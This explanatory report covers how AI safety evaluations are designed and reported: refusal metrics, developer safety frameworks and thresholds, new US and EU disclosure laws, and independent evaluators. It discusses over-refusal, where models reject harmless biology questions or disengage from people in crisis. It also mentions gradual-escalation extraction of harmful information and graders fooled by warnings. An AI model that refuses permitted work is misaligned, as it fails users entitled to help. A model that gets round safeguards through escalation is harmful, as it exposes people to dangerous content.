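Developers have often measured safety by how frequently a model refuses harmful requests. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, summarises Anthropic's case against relying on this measure. A model that refused every question about suicide could score very well while failing to support a person in crisis or direct them to human help. Anthropic argues that refusing to engage with that person is itself a failure.

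Anthropic considers a flat refusal rarely the right response in biology and cybersecurity. A model should help with legitimate requests there and withhold operational details that could enable harm. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. Suppose a test has 100 requests of each kind. One model refuses all 200, and another refuses 96 of the harmful requests and 4 of the harmless ones. The first model scores higher on refusing harmful requests, but it is useless to biologists, which only the refusal rate on harmless requests shows. For conversations about suicide, even these two rates are not enough, because the evaluator has to judge whether the reply helped.

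The recommendations also cover test length. Users can extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so Anthropic simulates whole conversations. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the model fails if it gives even one inappropriate reply. If 98% of a model's replies are appropriate and mistakes are independent, it passes 90% of five-reply conversations and 82% of ten-reply ones. A developer who applied a 95% pass mark set for single replies to these conversations would be using a borrowed threshold, and the same model would go from passing to failing.

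Anthropic's three priorities, which match parts of the list at the start of this section, are that developers should define what they want to measure before testing, check automated graders against people, and report uncertainty. To show why graders need checking, Business Standard gives the example of an automated judge that may rate a reply as safe because it includes a warning, even though the reply also contains harmful information. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for grant applicants, adds that researchers should state what counts as a pass or a fail and why it matters.

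The press coverage of the November post omits where a cutoff should come from and what should happen when a model crosses it. These are also the items most often missing from capability tests.

### What companies disclose, and what the law requires

Developers set out their thresholds in safety frameworks. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria and found all of them weak on defining acceptable risk. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because the criteria come partly from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would score 54%.

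Stelling and colleagues want each framework to require that when a measure of risk reaches a set value, a measure of the safeguards reaches a corresponding value. They also want the company to explain why that pairing keeps risk acceptable. In practice, many frameworks state that a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate", so an outsider can't predict what the company will do when a threshold is crossed. Several companies also measure risk relative to competitors, which could let them all lower their standards together.

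Some companies have weakened their commitments without explaining why. A list of changes makes this easier to notice. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, has separate sections on its revised thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons.

Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Scoring also involved judgment, although they published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

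Laws now require some of this disclosure. Developers of the most advanced models can comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must cover models used only internally and explain how the developer defines and assesses capability thresholds. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation of its framework, but Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. Breaking a promise to act on "severe" risk is harder to prove than breaking a promise to act at a stated score, so the fine could discourage precise thresholds.

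From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors may be able to examine unpublished evidence, but they will have trouble deciding whether a company applied its framework correctly if the framework doesn't specify which result would cross a threshold.

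### Secrecy, cost and box-ticking

Developers can't safely publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. STREAM lets a developer leave out hazardous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement about them. Anthropic has adopted a broader version of this approach. In October it began giving a METR team access much like an employee's, and METR publishes its conclusions.

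When readers have to trust a third party instead of checking the evidence themselves, the third party's independence matters. Anthropic agrees that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. But readers may still see little of the evidence. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report on Anthropic's research speed.

Most of the six listed items are not hazardous. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that a developer set a 60% cutoff in March, or that it has no evidence linking the score to laboratory success. The dangerous material is mainly in the questions and answers, and STREAM calls for only one example, which the developer can redact. Keeping the rest private also protects the test, because a model trained on the questions may recognise them.

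Fuller reporting takes little extra effort if the evaluator has done the work. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that many need only a few sentences. Their template is three pages long, and a developer can describe what its tests have in common, such as the type of attacker it has in mind, just once. A human baseline is expensive, but STREAM lets evaluators omit it if they explain why and give another point of comparison. Linking evidence is the most expensive item on the list because it may require a trial like the one with 153 novices, but an evaluator who has no such evidence can say so in one sentence.

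A checklist can also encourage box-ticking. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking concrete questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether the developer "described the test". A total score would still be easy to misuse. A report could omit both the scores that rule a capability in or out and the evidence that would have changed its conclusion, and still meet 21 of 23 criteria, or 91%. Calling that a good result would apply an exam-style pass mark to a reporting checklist. STREAM treats a report that misses full credit on any criterion as insufficient for independent scrutiny, and warns against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

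An evaluation can be well reported and still use a poor proxy. STREAM accepts fairly weak evidence linking a test to a capability, since it requires only a brief reason why the test is suitable. Its example cites expert consultants who describe laboratory troubleshooting as a necessary step, which is the weakest level of evidence in the medical hierarchy for surrogates. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues for a stricter requirement, that developers state and justify the assumptions behind their safety plans, including the assumption that a proxy task is valid. Some uncertainty would remain even then. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) considers it extremely likely that current tests overlook important threats or fail to draw out a model's full abilities, and a confidence interval around a score doesn't account for either problem.

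Clear reporting makes a weak argument easier to find. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had no complaint about how Anthropic's February risk report presented the available evidence on automated AI research, so it could concentrate on the argument. It found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it.
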